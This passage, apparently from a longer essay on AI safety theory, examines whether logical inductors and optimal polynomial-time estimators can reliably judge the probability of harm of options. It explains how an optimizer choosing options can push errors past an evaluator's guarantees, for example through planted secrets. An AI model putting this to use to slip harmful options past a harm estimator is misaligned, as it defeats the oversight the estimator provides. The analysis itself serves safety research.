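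With its advantage in computing time, the inductor can learn that options are dangerous without proving it. Suppose a fixed, efficient program produces an endless series of options, each of which provably has an exact probability of harm above 90%. Even if the proofs are far too long for anyone to find in time, a logical inductor's confidence on day n that the nth option is this dangerous approaches 100% as n grows. Otherwise, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying shares in these claims.

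But the theorem does not protect any particular decision. A trader that makes a million dollars once and then stops has not exploited the market, because its gains are bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed in any way on finitely many days, so its first million judgments could all be wrong.

Waiting until the beliefs are reliable isn't possible either, because nobody can compute in general how long that takes. Suppose a program could give, for each provable statement, the day after which its price stays above, say, 99 cents, and could do the same for any other threshold below a dollar. It could then be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises the related concern that calibrated learning guarantees good calibration only eventually, and that extreme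 values the evaluator has rarely encountered remain a danger.

Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is not for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". Allowing the traders less time would make the inductor faster, but it would also miss more patterns. There is also no obvious way to direct its computation toward the one statement on which a decision depends.

### The best efficient estimate

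*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) stays closer to ordinary Bayesian estimation. It begins with an example in which a car passes with the license plate 7614829, and a friend offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. The number is too large to factor mentally, but it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and combining that with the usual density of primes of that size gives about a 24% chance that it is prime. (The paper gets 22% because it rounds an intermediate figure.) The bet breaks even at about 9%, so it looks worth taking.

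The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses. It was still a reasonable bet because the friend was only guessing, but it would have been a terrible one against a friend who had chosen the number by multiplying those factors.

To make this precise, let x be a problem drawn from a stated distribution, and let f(x) be its correct answer, such as the exact posterior probability of harm. An efficient estimator P is optimal if every other efficient estimator Q satisfies

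E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε

where ε shrinks toward zero as the problems grow. P may be far from the correct answers, as long as no efficient method is noticeably closer on average.

A closely related condition is that no efficient test correlates with the estimator's errors. For every efficient test S,

|E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x)]| ≤ ε

although how fast ε shrinks may depend on the test. If S outputs 1 for a fraction s of the problems and 0 for the rest, the average error on the selected problems is at most ε/s. This resembles the quantilizer bound, except that positive and negative errors can cancel. It also limits the optimizer's curse, because "accept every option that scores above 5" is itself an efficient test. As with the quantilizer, the limit becomes useless if the test selects too few options.

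Kosoy and Appel proved that these estimators behave like probabilities in many ways. Under certain conditions they are well calibrated, and their estimates for two events that can't both happen add up correctly. An optimal estimator exists for every problem if the algorithm can use a short string of precomputed advice, but computing that advice may be impossible.

A more constructive result applies when a computer can efficiently generate problems together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The simulated pairs that train amortized networks meet this condition. For example, a simulated machine's fault status, coded as 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of the fault probability given its alarm. The result uses an estimator that tries every program up to a certain length on a small set of generated problems, selects the one with the smallest squared error, and runs it on the new problem.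 The length limit grows only with the logarithm of the available time. With a base-2 logarithm, a limit of a million steps per program would allow programs of about 20 bits, less than three characters of text.

These estimators can fail on planted secrets. The constant answer 1/2 is optimal for a hard-core bit of a random secret, but it is wrong every time if an optimizer chooses only secrets whose bit is 1. The optimizer's selection isn't an efficient test, because the optimizer starts from the secret, while a test sees only the published output. Any guarantee relative to a fixed class of tests rules out only the errors that a test in the class could detect.

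Kosoy and Appel also proved that two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average. On a rare input, though, one could give a 1% probability of harm and the other 99%. If a single high-stakes option were drawn at random from the stated distribution, this disagreement would be unlikely, and either estimate would be about as good as any efficient method could provide. But if an optimizer chose the option, the estimators' optimality would not limit the error in either estimate.
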